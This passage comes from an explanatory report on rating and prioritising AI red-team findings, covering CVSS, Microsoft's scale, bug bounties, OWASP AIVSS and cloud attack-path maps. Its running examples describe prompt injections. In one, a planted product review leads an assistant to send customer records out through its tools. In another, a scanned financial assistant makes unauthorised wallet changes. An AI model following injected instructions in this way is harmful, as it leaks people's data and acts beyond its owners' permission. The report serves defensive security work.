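| Wiz, 2026 | Cloud environments with MCP servers | 80%, with 5% exposed to the internet |
| Tenable, 2026 | Organisations with highly over-permissioned roles that AWS AI services can use | 18% |
| Tenable, 2025 | Organisations using Vertex AI Workbench with at least one notebook running under an over-permissioned default account | 77% |

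The first two figures come from Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) and measure how widespread AI is in the cloud, not how often companies misconfigure it. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, so an exposed MCP server may let outsiders reach those tools. The exposure figure comes from a summary by NHI Mgmt Group, which doesn't make clear whether the 5% refers to servers or environments. An exposed server may still require a login, so 5% isn't the share that outsiders can use.

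SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz, which Google now owns, examined configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. Wiz describes its figures as lower-bound estimates, not a measure of worldwide adoption. A scan can miss AI software it isn't built to detect, so the true shares in the sample could be higher.

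The 18% in Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) refers to roles that AI services can take on, whether or not an agent was using one, so it measures the opportunity for damage. According to Voice&Data, Tenable collected its cloud data between April and October 2025 and extended the AI part to December, before several of the controls described above existed. Tenable says companies rarely audit these permissions, so the new controls may not have changed many old roles.

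Tenable's older figure of 77% concerns notebooks, which are online workspaces where data scientists write and run code. The percentage is high partly because an organisation counts if even one of its notebooks is badly configured. The figure also covers only organisations that used this Google product, so it can't be compared directly with the 18%. Both figures are consistent with what Unit 42 found on Google's and AWS's platforms, where the excessive permissions came from defaults that customers had to replace.

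None of these surveys reports how often an exposed endpoint also has an over-permissioned identity and sensitive data within reach. The 5% and 18% figures can't be multiplied to estimate this, because they come from different samples and a team that neglects one setting may be more likely to neglect another. The kitchen shop can learn much more from its own account by checking which role its assistant uses, what that role can read and where the assistant can send data.

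## Rating the severity of a finding

Once the kitchen shop's developers know what its assistant can read and where it can send data, they can judge how much harm each finding could do. They can use the severity scale Microsoft publishes and uses for its own AI products, or the 0-to-10 scale security teams have long used for ordinary software flaws. Both are much better suited to rating stolen data than harmful content.

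### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do to someone else. If the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, the flaw is Critical when the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important when the victim has to click at least once. An injection that only influences the model's output is neither Critical nor Important.

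Microsoft evidently doesn't count ordinary use of an assistant as "user interaction". It scored EchoLeak as needing none, although the victim had to ask Copilot a question. By that standard, a review that steals a customer's address when the customer asks about a frying pan would also be Critical. SearchLeak needed a click, which points to Important, but Microsoft labelled it Critical. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because Microsoft describes its tables as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

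For information that an attacker extracts by questioning the model, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is.

| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive detail from a partly known training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
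| A sensitive property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's design or learned parameters | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

A model that reproduces most of a published novel would presumably get a Low rating, because the scale measures confidentiality, not copyright. A finding also counts only if the attacker can be confident enough that the information is correct, and that confidence is hard to demonstrate for a membership test on a commercial model.

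The method of attack can change the rating even when the harm is the same. Getting a model to reveal another user's confidential input is rated Important, but stealing that user's data through a prompt injection that requires no click is rated Critical.

Revealing a system prompt is no longer a vulnerability under the current rules. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the scale, listed prompt extraction as a vulnerability type whose severity depended on how sensitive the prompt was. The change makes sense if a leaked prompt is a step towards harm and not harm in itself. But Microsoft's red team found that it can be an important step in attacks on agents.

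Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content, so its staff can't use its severity scale to compare instructions for a nerve agent with an offensive joke. It lists 11 categories of harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm and weapons information, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. It considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model.

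When Microsoft introduced the scale, it said the scale excluded manipulated responses shown only to the attacker. This is reasonable for the insulting poem that a visitor gets the kitchen shop's assistant to write, but less so for weapons instructions, which could hurt many other people even if only the attacker sees them.

### What bounty programmes pay for

Companies also show their priorities through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic separate jailbreaks from attacks on users and systems.

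| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and injections | Up to $20,000 for altering a victim's account or data in a flagship product | Up to $7,500 under the safety programme; an injection must work at least half the time | Flaws in its infrastructure and code, with steps to reproduce them |
| Jailbreaks | Out of scope under the rules before October 2025 | Out of scope, apart from occasional private programmes | Out of scope for the security programme; a separate one pays up to $35,000 |

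Google launched its dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of qualifying injections, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. According to SecurityWeek, the reward depends on both the harm and the product. Stealing sensitive data pays up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in others. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate the programme, accepted an extracted system prompt only if it contained sensitive information, such as a password.

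In March, OpenAI (2026) set its 50% threshold for injections that hijack a victim's agent. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the top reward of $7,500 is for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems. The kitchen shop's example finding worked in 6 of 40 attempts, or 15%, so it would not meet the threshold. The threshold probably spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what the shop can ignore, because an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed.

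Anthropic's security policy from May 2026 directs jailbreak reports to a different address. Anthropic also pays only one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause, which discourages researchers from submitting variants of one attack. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes its jailbreak programme, which rewards a universal method that gets past the company's classifiers and draws out detailed answers about biological threats. Anthropic pays more when the answers are more accurate and detailed, so it grades content, but only on this subject.

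*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a similar OpenAI programme, which offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions. The programme was open for about three months and covered only GPT-5.5 in one product. The post also criticises OpenAI for not letting outsiders see which reports it accepts or why.

These sums don't form a severity scale. Anthropic's top jailbreak reward is nearly five times OpenAI's top reward under its public safety programme, but the two companies are paying for different information. Serious flaws can earn very little. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports on injections that could steal access keys through coding agents. Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500. None of the three companies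 published an advisory or assigned a CVE number for these flaws, so a business that looks only at public flaw databases would have found no severity rating for them.

Most AI companies give researchers less guidance than these three. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *"Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features"* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among policies with a stated position, 71% accepted prompt injections and 27% jailbreaks. In the incidents they compared with these policies, harmful content was the more common problem. Vendors' policies are therefore a better guide to what security teams know how to handle than to what goes wrong most often.

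### How CVSS works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the US-based non-profit FIRST, is the usual way to score software flaws. An assessor chooses a value for each of several metrics, and a formula turns the values into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

FIRST divides the metrics of CVSS version 3.1 into three groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and should be the same for everyone. Temporal metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether working attack code exists. Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. They let an assessor replace any base metric with a "modified" one that fits the deployment, and give more weight to confidentiality, integrity or availability if the organisation especially depends on it.

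Vendors and public databases usually publish only the base score. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* stresses that this score measures severity, not risk, so organisations need to add their own analysis of exposure and threats. Cloud context is part of that analysis, and a team that sorts its findings by published scores leaves it out.

### EchoLeak's score in two deployments

Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) gives EchoLeak a score of 9.3 and lists its base metrics in shorthand, such as AV:N for an attack over a network. The table explains each metric and shows what changes in a hypothetical deployment that requires a login, keeps the effect within one component and exposes little data. The table's weights come from FIRST.

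| Metric | EchoLeak | Weight | Hypothetical deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Over a network | 0.85 | Same | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 | Same | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 | Low: an ordinary account (MPR:L) | 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 | Same | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed: the effect spreads to other components | – | Unchanged (MS:U) | – |
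| Confidentiality (C) | High loss | 0.56 | Low loss (MC:L) | 0.22 |
| Integrity (I) | Low loss | 0.22 | Same | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | No loss | 0 | Same | 0 |

Scope has no weight because it determines which version of the formula applies. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US standards agency, sets out both versions. The first step for EchoLeak is to combine the three kinds of loss:

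1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

With a changed scope, the impact is:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 4.717

Exploitability is a constant multiplied by the first four weights:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

A changed scope also adds 8% to the total, so the result is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, which gives the published score of 9.3.

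In the hypothetical deployment, the combined loss falls to 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.3916. Because the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × 0.3916 = 2.514. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835. The sum is 5.349, which rounds up to 5.4. The optional metrics stay at their neutral values, so they don't affect the result.

These changes reduce the same flaw from Critical to Medium. If the assessor applies them one at a time, the login requirement lowers the score to 8.5, the unchanged scope to 7.1 and the smaller amount of data to 5.4. Removing all the confidential data would lower it only to 4.3, because the attacker could still tamper with something.

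Each change must fit the attack as well as the deployment. EchoLeak's attacker never used Copilot, so requiring employees to log in to it would not justify the lower value for privileges. That value would be justified only if the attacker also needed an account, for example because the assistant read messages only from registered users. An assessor who overlooks this could underrate a flaw that any stranger can exploit.

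A single judgement can change a finding's severity rating. Microsoft and the US database disagreed over whether SearchLeak needed user interaction. For a remote attack that needs no account and exposes a lot of data within one component, the formula gives 6.5 (Medium) if the victim has to act, which was Microsoft's score, and 7.5 (High) if not, which was the US database's.

### What CVSS captures poorly

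CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. The closest metric is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Changing it to high would lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5, whether the attack worked half the time or once in a thousand attempts. The base score is also supposed to stay constant over time, but a provider can change an attack's success rate overnight by updating the model.

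*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that experts also give each finding separate ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, how consistently it recurs, how easily similar prompts trigger it and how new it is. The ratings for recurrence and similar prompts would help the kitchen shop. Novelty matters more to a researcher than to the shop, since a well-known attack can steal an address just as well as a new one.

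The formula fits harm from content even less well. A model that explains how to make a weapon may expose no confidential data, alter no records and interrupt no service. All three losses are then zero, so the score is zero whatever the answer contained. An assessor can call the answer a loss of integrity, but that puts it in the same category as an answer that gives the wrong delivery date.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other methods to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, injections and model theft. The scores varied very little between types of attack, so they would be little help in ranking findings. Three language models proposed the ratings and people checked them, which may have made the scores more alike than independent experts' scores would have been. The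 paper also rated the attacks without considering a particular deployment, though much of the difference between findings comes from the deployment.

CVSS also handles chains of weaknesses badly. Microsoft could score the EchoLeak chain as one flaw because all the parts belonged to Microsoft. In the kitchen shop, the chain might combine an injection, a role that can read every customer record and a network that allows data out. The role and the network are the shop's own settings, which normally have no CVE number or score, so the injection could be scored by itself and look minor.

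*SkillVetBench* (2026) offers some evidence of this problem in "skills", the add-on packages that give agents new abilities. Skills that could expose data had an average CVSS score of only 1.84 and those with supply-chain risks 2.30, compared with 4.16 for command injection. A language model acting as judge nevertheless called the first two groups suspicious, because their instructions could lead an agent to send data out or load harmful components later. The two methods therefore disagree. *SkillVetBench* presents this as proof of the judge's value, but someone would have to check the skills to find out which method was right.

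### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. In March, Huang (2026) announced the current draft in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The draft requires CVSS version 4.0, which replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for the flawed system and any others the attack affects. The 5.4 from the EchoLeak example therefore can't be used in the formula.

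The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. They are autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, links to other agents and the ability to modify itself. If *B* is the CVSS score and *F* the sum of the factors, the formula in OWASP's document is:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*] × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection. OWASP set the minimum at 0.67 because it doubts that any defence can remove all the risk from an agent, but it plans to adjust this provisional figure as evidence comes in.

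In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5. The increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the total to 7.1, or High. OWASP concludes that the main risk comes from the deployment, and therefore advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the original flaw. This advice is sensible because nobody knows how to patch the flaw.

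The score itself is less convincing. OWASP gives the assistant the full mark for self-modification, but its rubric reserves that mark for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. This assistant has no tools and only changes its goal. With half a mark, it would score 6.7, which is Medium. A second assessor should check any rating that depends on one debatable half-mark.

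Raising every score also makes findings harder to tell apart. The table counts OWASP's ten worked examples by severity.

| Severity | By CVSS | By AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equal, because the gap between 9.4 and 9.7 has no precise meaning. Seven of the ten examples therefore tie for first place. The examples all assume weak protection and illustrate serious risks, so scores for real findings might be more spread out. But in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5 and no effective defences, any flaw with a public demonstration would score at least 6.3, even if its CVSS score were zero.

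The ten factors also carry equal weight, so being hard to audit counts as much as having powerful tools. None of them directly measures data sensitivity, so it affects the total only through CVSS. The kitchen shop could use the factors as a checklist of what to restrict and put less trust in the total.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) adds layers for regulation, technical exposure and deployment. It also uses simulations to show the range a score might fall in, since a single number hides how unpredictable AI systems are. The range addresses a weakness of CVSS, but it is only as accurate as the likelihoods people enter, and few companies know those for their own assistants.

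### Scoring a whole attack

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) keeps CVSS but applies it to chains of attack steps. It maps these chains in an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it underneath. The case study is an LLM-based hospital assistant, and the attacker's goals are to interfere with treatment, leak patients' records or make the service unavailable.

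Each step gets only an exploitability score, calculated with the same formula as EchoLeak's 3.887. Harm is counted once, at the goal, because counting it at every step would exaggerate the severity of long attacks. The score comes from the easiest way in when the attacker can choose between several, and from the hardest step when the attack needs more than one.

In the paper's example, an attacker can gain access in two ways, which score 2.8 and 1.6, and must then carry out an injection, which scores 2.1. The attacker picks the easier way in, so access scores 2.8. The injection is harder than gaining access, so the whole attack scores 2.1. A severe loss of confidentiality adds 3.6 (6.42 × 0.56), for a total of 5.7.

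This answers part of the criticism from Mansour Bahar and Wazan. Two identical injections can get different scores if one leads to patients' records and the other to a public leaflet. The tree also shows where a single defence would block several attacks. The researchers give each defence a cost level from 1 to 4 so that teams can compare them. Alarms and logs don't change the score, since they make an attack easier to notice but no harder to carry out.

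Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that an injection becomes more complex if at least half of the ways in are complex, which can make a partial fix look better than it is. Suppose an attacker can reach the kitchen shop's assistant equally easily through reviews or emails, and the shop secures only the reviews. With the metrics in one of the paper's examples, the injection's score would drop from 2.8 to 1.6, even though an attack by email would be as easy as before. Basing the complexity on the easiest remaining way in would avoid this mistake.

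Letting the hardest step set the score also ignores the length of the chain. If three independent steps each work half the time, the whole attack works about one time in eight, but it gets the same score as one such step. The method also leaves out attacks that spread to other systems, which limits its use for cloud deployments where one identity can access several services. Its main strength is that the shop can use it on a design, before building anything a red team could attack.

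### Decisions instead of scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numeric score. The assessor answers a few questions, including whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw and how badly an attack would affect the organisation's mission. The answers determine how urgently to act. Two organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw, and each can see which answer caused the difference.

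OWASP is drafting a version of SSVC for AI agents, to use alongside AIVSS. SSVC was one of the methods whose results barely varied across the 56 attacks that Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated. This would count more against SSVC if the attacks had been rated for a real organisation. SSVC's question about the organisation's mission has no real answer for an attack taken from a research paper.

The question about exploitation is harder to fix. Vendors sometimes patch injection flaws without publishing anything, and an organisation with poor logs may not know that someone has attacked it, so "no known exploitation" may mean only that nobody has looked. OWASP also argues that turning a demonstration against an agent into a real attack takes very little work, because an attacker can often reuse the demonstration's text without writing any code.

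For the kitchen shop, the priority would depend mostly on the question about the mission. If a planted review can send customers' addresses to a stranger, the shop should act immediately, even if there is no sign of an attack and the method works only 15% of the time. The fix can wait for the next update if the review can only make the assistant praise a bad frying pan.

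## Ranking findings by attack paths through the cloud

Attack-path analysis maps findings, permissions, data and network rules together, and ranks each finding by what an attacker could use it to reach. Researchers developed the method for ordinary computer networks, and cloud-security companies now sell versions that cover AI applications.

### Building and searching the map

The kitchen shop would start by listing its AI endpoints, the machines they run on, the identities those machines use, the tools the assistant can call and its data stores. It should also list every place where a stranger can leave text for the assistant to read, such as the reviews page and the support inbox. Software can compile much of this inventory from the cloud account, but a tool that the shop's developers wrote may appear only in their code.

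The shop then draws an arrow from the assistant to its role to show that an attacker who controls the assistant can use the role's permissions. It also draws an arrow from the role to each data store the role can read.

Like an attack tree, the map has to distinguish steps that need two things at once from steps that can be done in more than one way. Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* makes the same distinction. Stealing an address takes both a role that can read it and a way to send it out, which can be either an email tool or a web request. A search that ignored this difference would report a possible theft from an assistant that can't send anything.

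Next, the shop attaches each red-team finding to the endpoint where testers produced it. If a review made the assistant call a tool that nobody had asked it to use, the shop draws an arrow from the reviews page to the assistant's tools. If a visitor only got the assistant to write an insulting poem, the shop draws no such arrow, because the visitor gained no control over the tools.

A program can now search for routes from places an attacker can reach to the targets the shop most wants to protect, such as the customer database or a role that can change other roles' permissions. It can search forwards from the reviews page to find everything a reviewer could reach, or backwards from the payroll files to find every route to them.

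To rank a finding, the kitchen shop can remove the finding's arrow from the attack graph and search again. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, describe a program called NetSPA that ranks network repairs in this way. It calculates how much of a network's total value an attacker could capture, then recalculates with the flaws on one machine fixed. The bigger the drop, the higher the repair ranks. NetSPA also tests some repairs together, because if three web servers all lead to the same database, fixing only one leaves the database exposed. Similarly, if both an injection and a faulty login lead to the shop's customer records, each repair looks worthless when tested alone, even though the shop needs both.

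### One injection in three deployments

Suppose testers plant instructions in a product review, and the shop's assistant follows them in 6 of 40 attempts. The shop runs the same model in three deployments. All three display answers as plain text, so links and images can't carry data out.

| Deployment | Path | Worst result | Single change that breaks the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public support assistant whose role can read the whole customer database and whose web tool can contact any site | Review → assistant → role → customer database → web tool → attacker's server | The attacker gets every customer's record | Let the web tool contact only the shop's own services |
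| Internal assistant whose role can read only the order an employee has open, with an email tool that can write to anyone | Review → assistant → role → open order → email tool → attacker | The attacker gets one customer's details per success | Let the email tool write only to the customer who placed the order |
| Public product guide with no tools and no private data | Review → assistant → answer | A customer gets bad advice about a frying pan | Keep reviews out of what the guide reads |

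The table lists the deployments in the order the shop should fix them. Sorting them by internet exposure would have put the product guide before the internal assistant, although the guide has nothing to steal. As with EchoLeak, the attacker doesn't need to log in to the internal assistant, because the assistant reads the review when an employee asks about the product.

The attack succeeds 15% of the time in each deployment. In the public support assistant, a single success could expose the whole database, and there is a 96% chance of at least one success in 20 independent conversations that include the review. In the internal assistant, 20 such conversations would expose only three orders on average.

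Each change breaks only the path shown. A visitor who typed similar instructions into the public support assistant might see other customers' records in its reply, without using the web tool. The shop should therefore also restrict the role to the logged-in customer's orders, which would block both paths to other customers' orders. Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points* uses the term "choke point" for a place like this role, where several paths meet and one fix can break them all.

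### Wiz's integrations with TrojAI and Pillar

In 2026, Wiz announced integrations that add red-team findings to its map of a customer's cloud, the Security Graph. According to Wiz, AI red-teaming software from one partner, TrojAI, takes a list of the customer's models and endpoints from Wiz, automatically tests them for weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leakage, and sends the findings back to the graph. The other, Pillar Security, runs black-box tests on a schedule the customer chooses. These tests also check whether an attacker can misuse an agent's tools.

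Wiz then connects the results to the identities and data around each endpoint. Google Cloud's *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz* says Wiz models how an attacker could move between systems, gain more permissions and reach data. Wiz is meant to show which findings an attacker could exploit and who should fix them.

Wiz says Pillar's tests give customers "validated attack paths, not theoretical alerts". If a tester gets an agent to make a forbidden tool call and stops there, the test validates the path only up to that call, and the rest is still inferred from the agent's permissions. Customers should therefore check which steps the testers carried out.

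In an example from Wiz (2026), the company's automated attacker, Red Agent, found a public chatbot that its owner had never meant to expose. The chatbot's server accepted fake login tokens, and Red Agent then asked the chatbot for names, addresses and confidential company information. On the Security Graph, Wiz connected the chatbot's endpoint to the machine behind it, that machine's role and the database. Red Agent reached the data itself, which is much stronger evidence than a permission that might allow access, but doing so meant retrieving real people's details.

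Wiz's accounts of the integrations explain how the method works but provide no evidence of its benefits, such as figures on whether customers chose better repairs or had fewer breaches afterwards.

### Microsoft's and Google's versions

Microsoft and Google document similar analysis in their own cloud-security products. The table compares the three companies' descriptions.

| | Wiz with TrojAI or Pillar | Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Google Security Command Center |
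|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of AI weaknesses | Red-team tests of endpoints | Agents' tools, settings and exposure | Agents' permissions, settings and known software flaws |
| Where paths start | Systems that outsiders can reach | An entry point outside the organisation | The public internet |
| What determines priority | Test results and cloud context | Exposure, permissions and the importance of the target | How often a simulated attacker succeeds, and the target's value |
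| Timing | Pillar's tests run on the customer's schedule | A repaired path can take up to 24 hours to disappear | Simulations run about every six hours |

Microsoft says Defender also probes exposed systems to confirm that outsiders can reach them, which reduces false alarms. For each path, Defender separates fixes that would break the path from those that would only reduce the risk. Microsoft (2026) reports that more than half of the successful attacks it detects on cloud workloads result from misconfigurations. This finding supports mapping a customer's settings, but the figure comes from Microsoft's own product and covers all cloud workloads, not just AI.

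To identify agents at risk of indirect injection, Microsoft looks at which tools they have, how their owners have configured them and how much damage misuse could do. This can flag an agent that nobody has tested. A red-team finding can add evidence of how often an injection would succeed, which the configuration can't show.

Google's simulated attacker tries to reach resources that the customer has marked as high, medium or low priority, worth 10, 5 or 1. A resource's score is roughly its priority value multiplied by the share of simulations in which the attacker reaches it. A high-priority database that the attacker reaches in 40% of simulations would score about 4. For findings, Google also multiplies by the number of valuable resources exposed. A finding that exposes only that database would score about 4, while one that exposes ten medium-priority storage buckets at the same rate would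 score about 20. The kitchen shop might still want to fix the first finding sooner if the database holds every customer's address. Google warns that its scores won't accurately reflect a customer's priorities until the customer chooses which resources count as valuable.

Google Cloud says its AI Protection service treats agents and MCP servers as valuable resources and flags agents with excessive permissions. Its overview of the service doesn't mention importing red-team findings, a feature Wiz offers.

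The companies also differ on what it means to find no paths. Microsoft tells customers that an empty list is "a positive security signal". Google warns that a score of zero doesn't mean no risk, because its simulations leave out insiders, previously unknown flaws and third-party infrastructure. Google's advice is safer, since an attacker may know a route that the map doesn't include.

### Palo Alto Networks' two scans

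An attack-path map can't rank a weakness that the red team missed. In *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, Palo Alto Networks scanned a financial assistant it had built for its own research. The assistant got a risk score of 11 out of 100 on a standard library of attacks. Attempts to elicit harmful content all failed, but the system prompt leaked every time and about 20% of injections worked.

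The company then used a program that questioned the assistant about its tools and database before designing attacks. This scan gave a score of 71. One attack altered balances across 88 wallets and, according to the assistant, moved $440,000. The company's logs recorded the assistant's unauthorised changes. Another attack obtained three users' financial records.

This is one test of one assistant, run by a vendor that sells the scanner. The vendor doesn't explain how it calculates the scores, and it credits the increase to persistent, adaptive attacks as well as knowledge of the system. The wallet attack worked only on the fifth attempt, so we can't tell from this example how much of the increase came from knowing about the tools.

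Injections sometimes worked even in the standard scan. If the company had put that finding on a map beside a tool that withdraws money, it would have had good reason to investigate further despite the score of 11.

### Evidence from older networks

No independent study appears to have tested whether ranking AI findings by attack path leads to better repairs. The closest evidence, from ordinary networks, is mixed.

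Lippmann and colleagues tried NetSPA on three real networks with between 200 and 3,400 computers. Vulnerability scans typically found flaws on hundreds of machines, but NetSPA usually reduced the number that needed checking by hand to fewer than ten. Those checks found incorrect firewall rules, servers that needed patches and some false alarms. This would save a small team a lot of work, but NetSPA's developers ran the trials themselves, without a comparison group, and they don't report testing whether an attacker could get in through the machines NetSPA set aside.

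*Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) uses a small example network to show how ranking flaws by attack path can change the order of repairs. Sorting by CVSS score would put the flaws on internal machines first and the outward-facing machine's flaw, which scored 7.5, last. Fixing that flaw earlier would close off many of an outside attacker's routes. The example shows why the order might matter, but it doesn't show whether companies that rank flaws by attack path suffer fewer breaches.

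The strongest evidence against the method comes from Sommestad and Sandström's *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (2015). They gave MulVAL, a widely cited academic program, the results of a vulnerability scan and details of eight simulated organisations' networks. MulVAL predicted which of the 199 machines an attacker could take over completely. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists then attacked the networks for two days with publicly available tools.

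| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to take over | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible to take over | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The attackers took control of 20% of all the machines, so picking machines to protect at random would have worked better than following MulVAL's list.

The scanner had missed the flaws that the attackers used on all 34 of the supposedly safe machines. Adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven of the predictions. The other 27 stayed wrong because MulVAL treated remote attacks as giving only limited access, when these attacks gave full control. With both errors corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers. Counting limited access as a success also predicted all 40, but it marked most of the other machines as vulnerable, which would have given a repair team little guidance.

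Some of the 74 machines that MulVAL listed but the attackers didn't take over may still have been vulnerable, since the attackers had only two days. Sommestad and Sandström also caution that they tested one program with one scanner on unusually vulnerable networks. The two-day limit doesn't explain the 34 machines that MulVAL wrongly listed as safe.

Cloud maps use permissions read directly from the cloud provider, which should be more accurate than a scanner's search for software flaws. This answers only part of the objection, because an analyst can still misjudge what a weakness allows. If the kitchen shop records an injection as only changing an answer, when it can also trigger a tool, the shop will repeat MulVAL's mistake.

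In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026), two graph methods identified the same route as the incident record of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. This more recent result is encouraging but inconclusive, because it covers a single past attack and the researchers left the choice of which flaws to fix for later work.

Maps may also help people repair a finding without breaking the application. Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, asked language models to fix insecure settings in a simulated healthcare system. The system ran on Kubernetes, software that manages applications across many machines. When the right fix depended on how the system's parts worked together, live information about those connections raised the share of correct fixes from 11.1% to 78.0%. It made no difference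 to the other fixes. Shaikh's program also ranks attack paths, but the study didn't measure whether the ranking helped.

A fair test of path-based ranking could follow *Ties at the Top* (2026), which compares two ways of ranking ordinary software flaws. Each method selects the same number of flaws using only the information available at the time. The researchers then count how many later appear in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws. For AI findings, testers could take the top ten by severity and the top ten by attack path, then have a new red team try to steal test data using each one. This would avoid relying on public reports of attacks, which are scarce for AI applications.

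### Missing links and changing permissions

Maps of AI applications are especially likely to miss routes that carry text. *LogJack* (2026) studies agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can sometimes repair them. When an application fails, it may copy a user's input into its error log, so a stranger's text can reach an agent with powerful permissions. A map of permissions would show that the agent can read the log, but not that a stranger can influence its contents.

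Nagaraja and Bahsi also point out that attack graphs need detailed settings that often aren't available until late in development. Until then, a team may have to rely on an attack tree.

Vendors reply that better discovery will fill many of these gaps. Wiz says it analyses code and running software to identify agents that customers built, and that Red Agent searches for undocumented endpoints. Researchers are also adapting the maps to agents. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes ATAG, a system that adds agents and their known weaknesses to MulVAL. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph that records what an agent has done as well as what it can do. An investigator could then trace a suspicious text through the agent's memory and actions to other agents. So far, its evaluation consists of four case studies.

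The kitchen shop could also cautiously assume that strangers can write to any text source until someone shows otherwise, just as NetSPA assumes that an attacker will exploit any flaw within reach. This would reduce the number of missed paths but add many unlikely ones. MulVAL had already found almost 500,000 paths in Sommestad and Sandström's networks, far too many for anyone to read.

A map can also go out of date within hours. A change in the cloud account doesn't trigger a new Google simulation, and a large organisation may get only one a day. If a developer gives the assistant's role access to payroll files for an hour, that access may never appear on the map, although an attacker could use it.

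Defenders can monitor permission changes separately, and Google has a service that looks for suspicious ones. The shop could also search the map before approving a new permission, much as Lippmann and colleagues propose testing changes to firewall rules. A change that completes a path to customer data would then need a second person's approval. Neither measure detects changes in the model's behaviour, so the shop should also repeat important red-team tests after a model update.

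### Harmful content with no data at the end

A jailbreak that produces self-harm advice may not lead to a database or a powerful role, so a search for paths to such targets will rank it low or omit it. CVSS has much the same problem. Wiz lists toxic content among the risks that its TrojAI integration addresses, but doesn't explain in its description how an attack path would help rank that risk.

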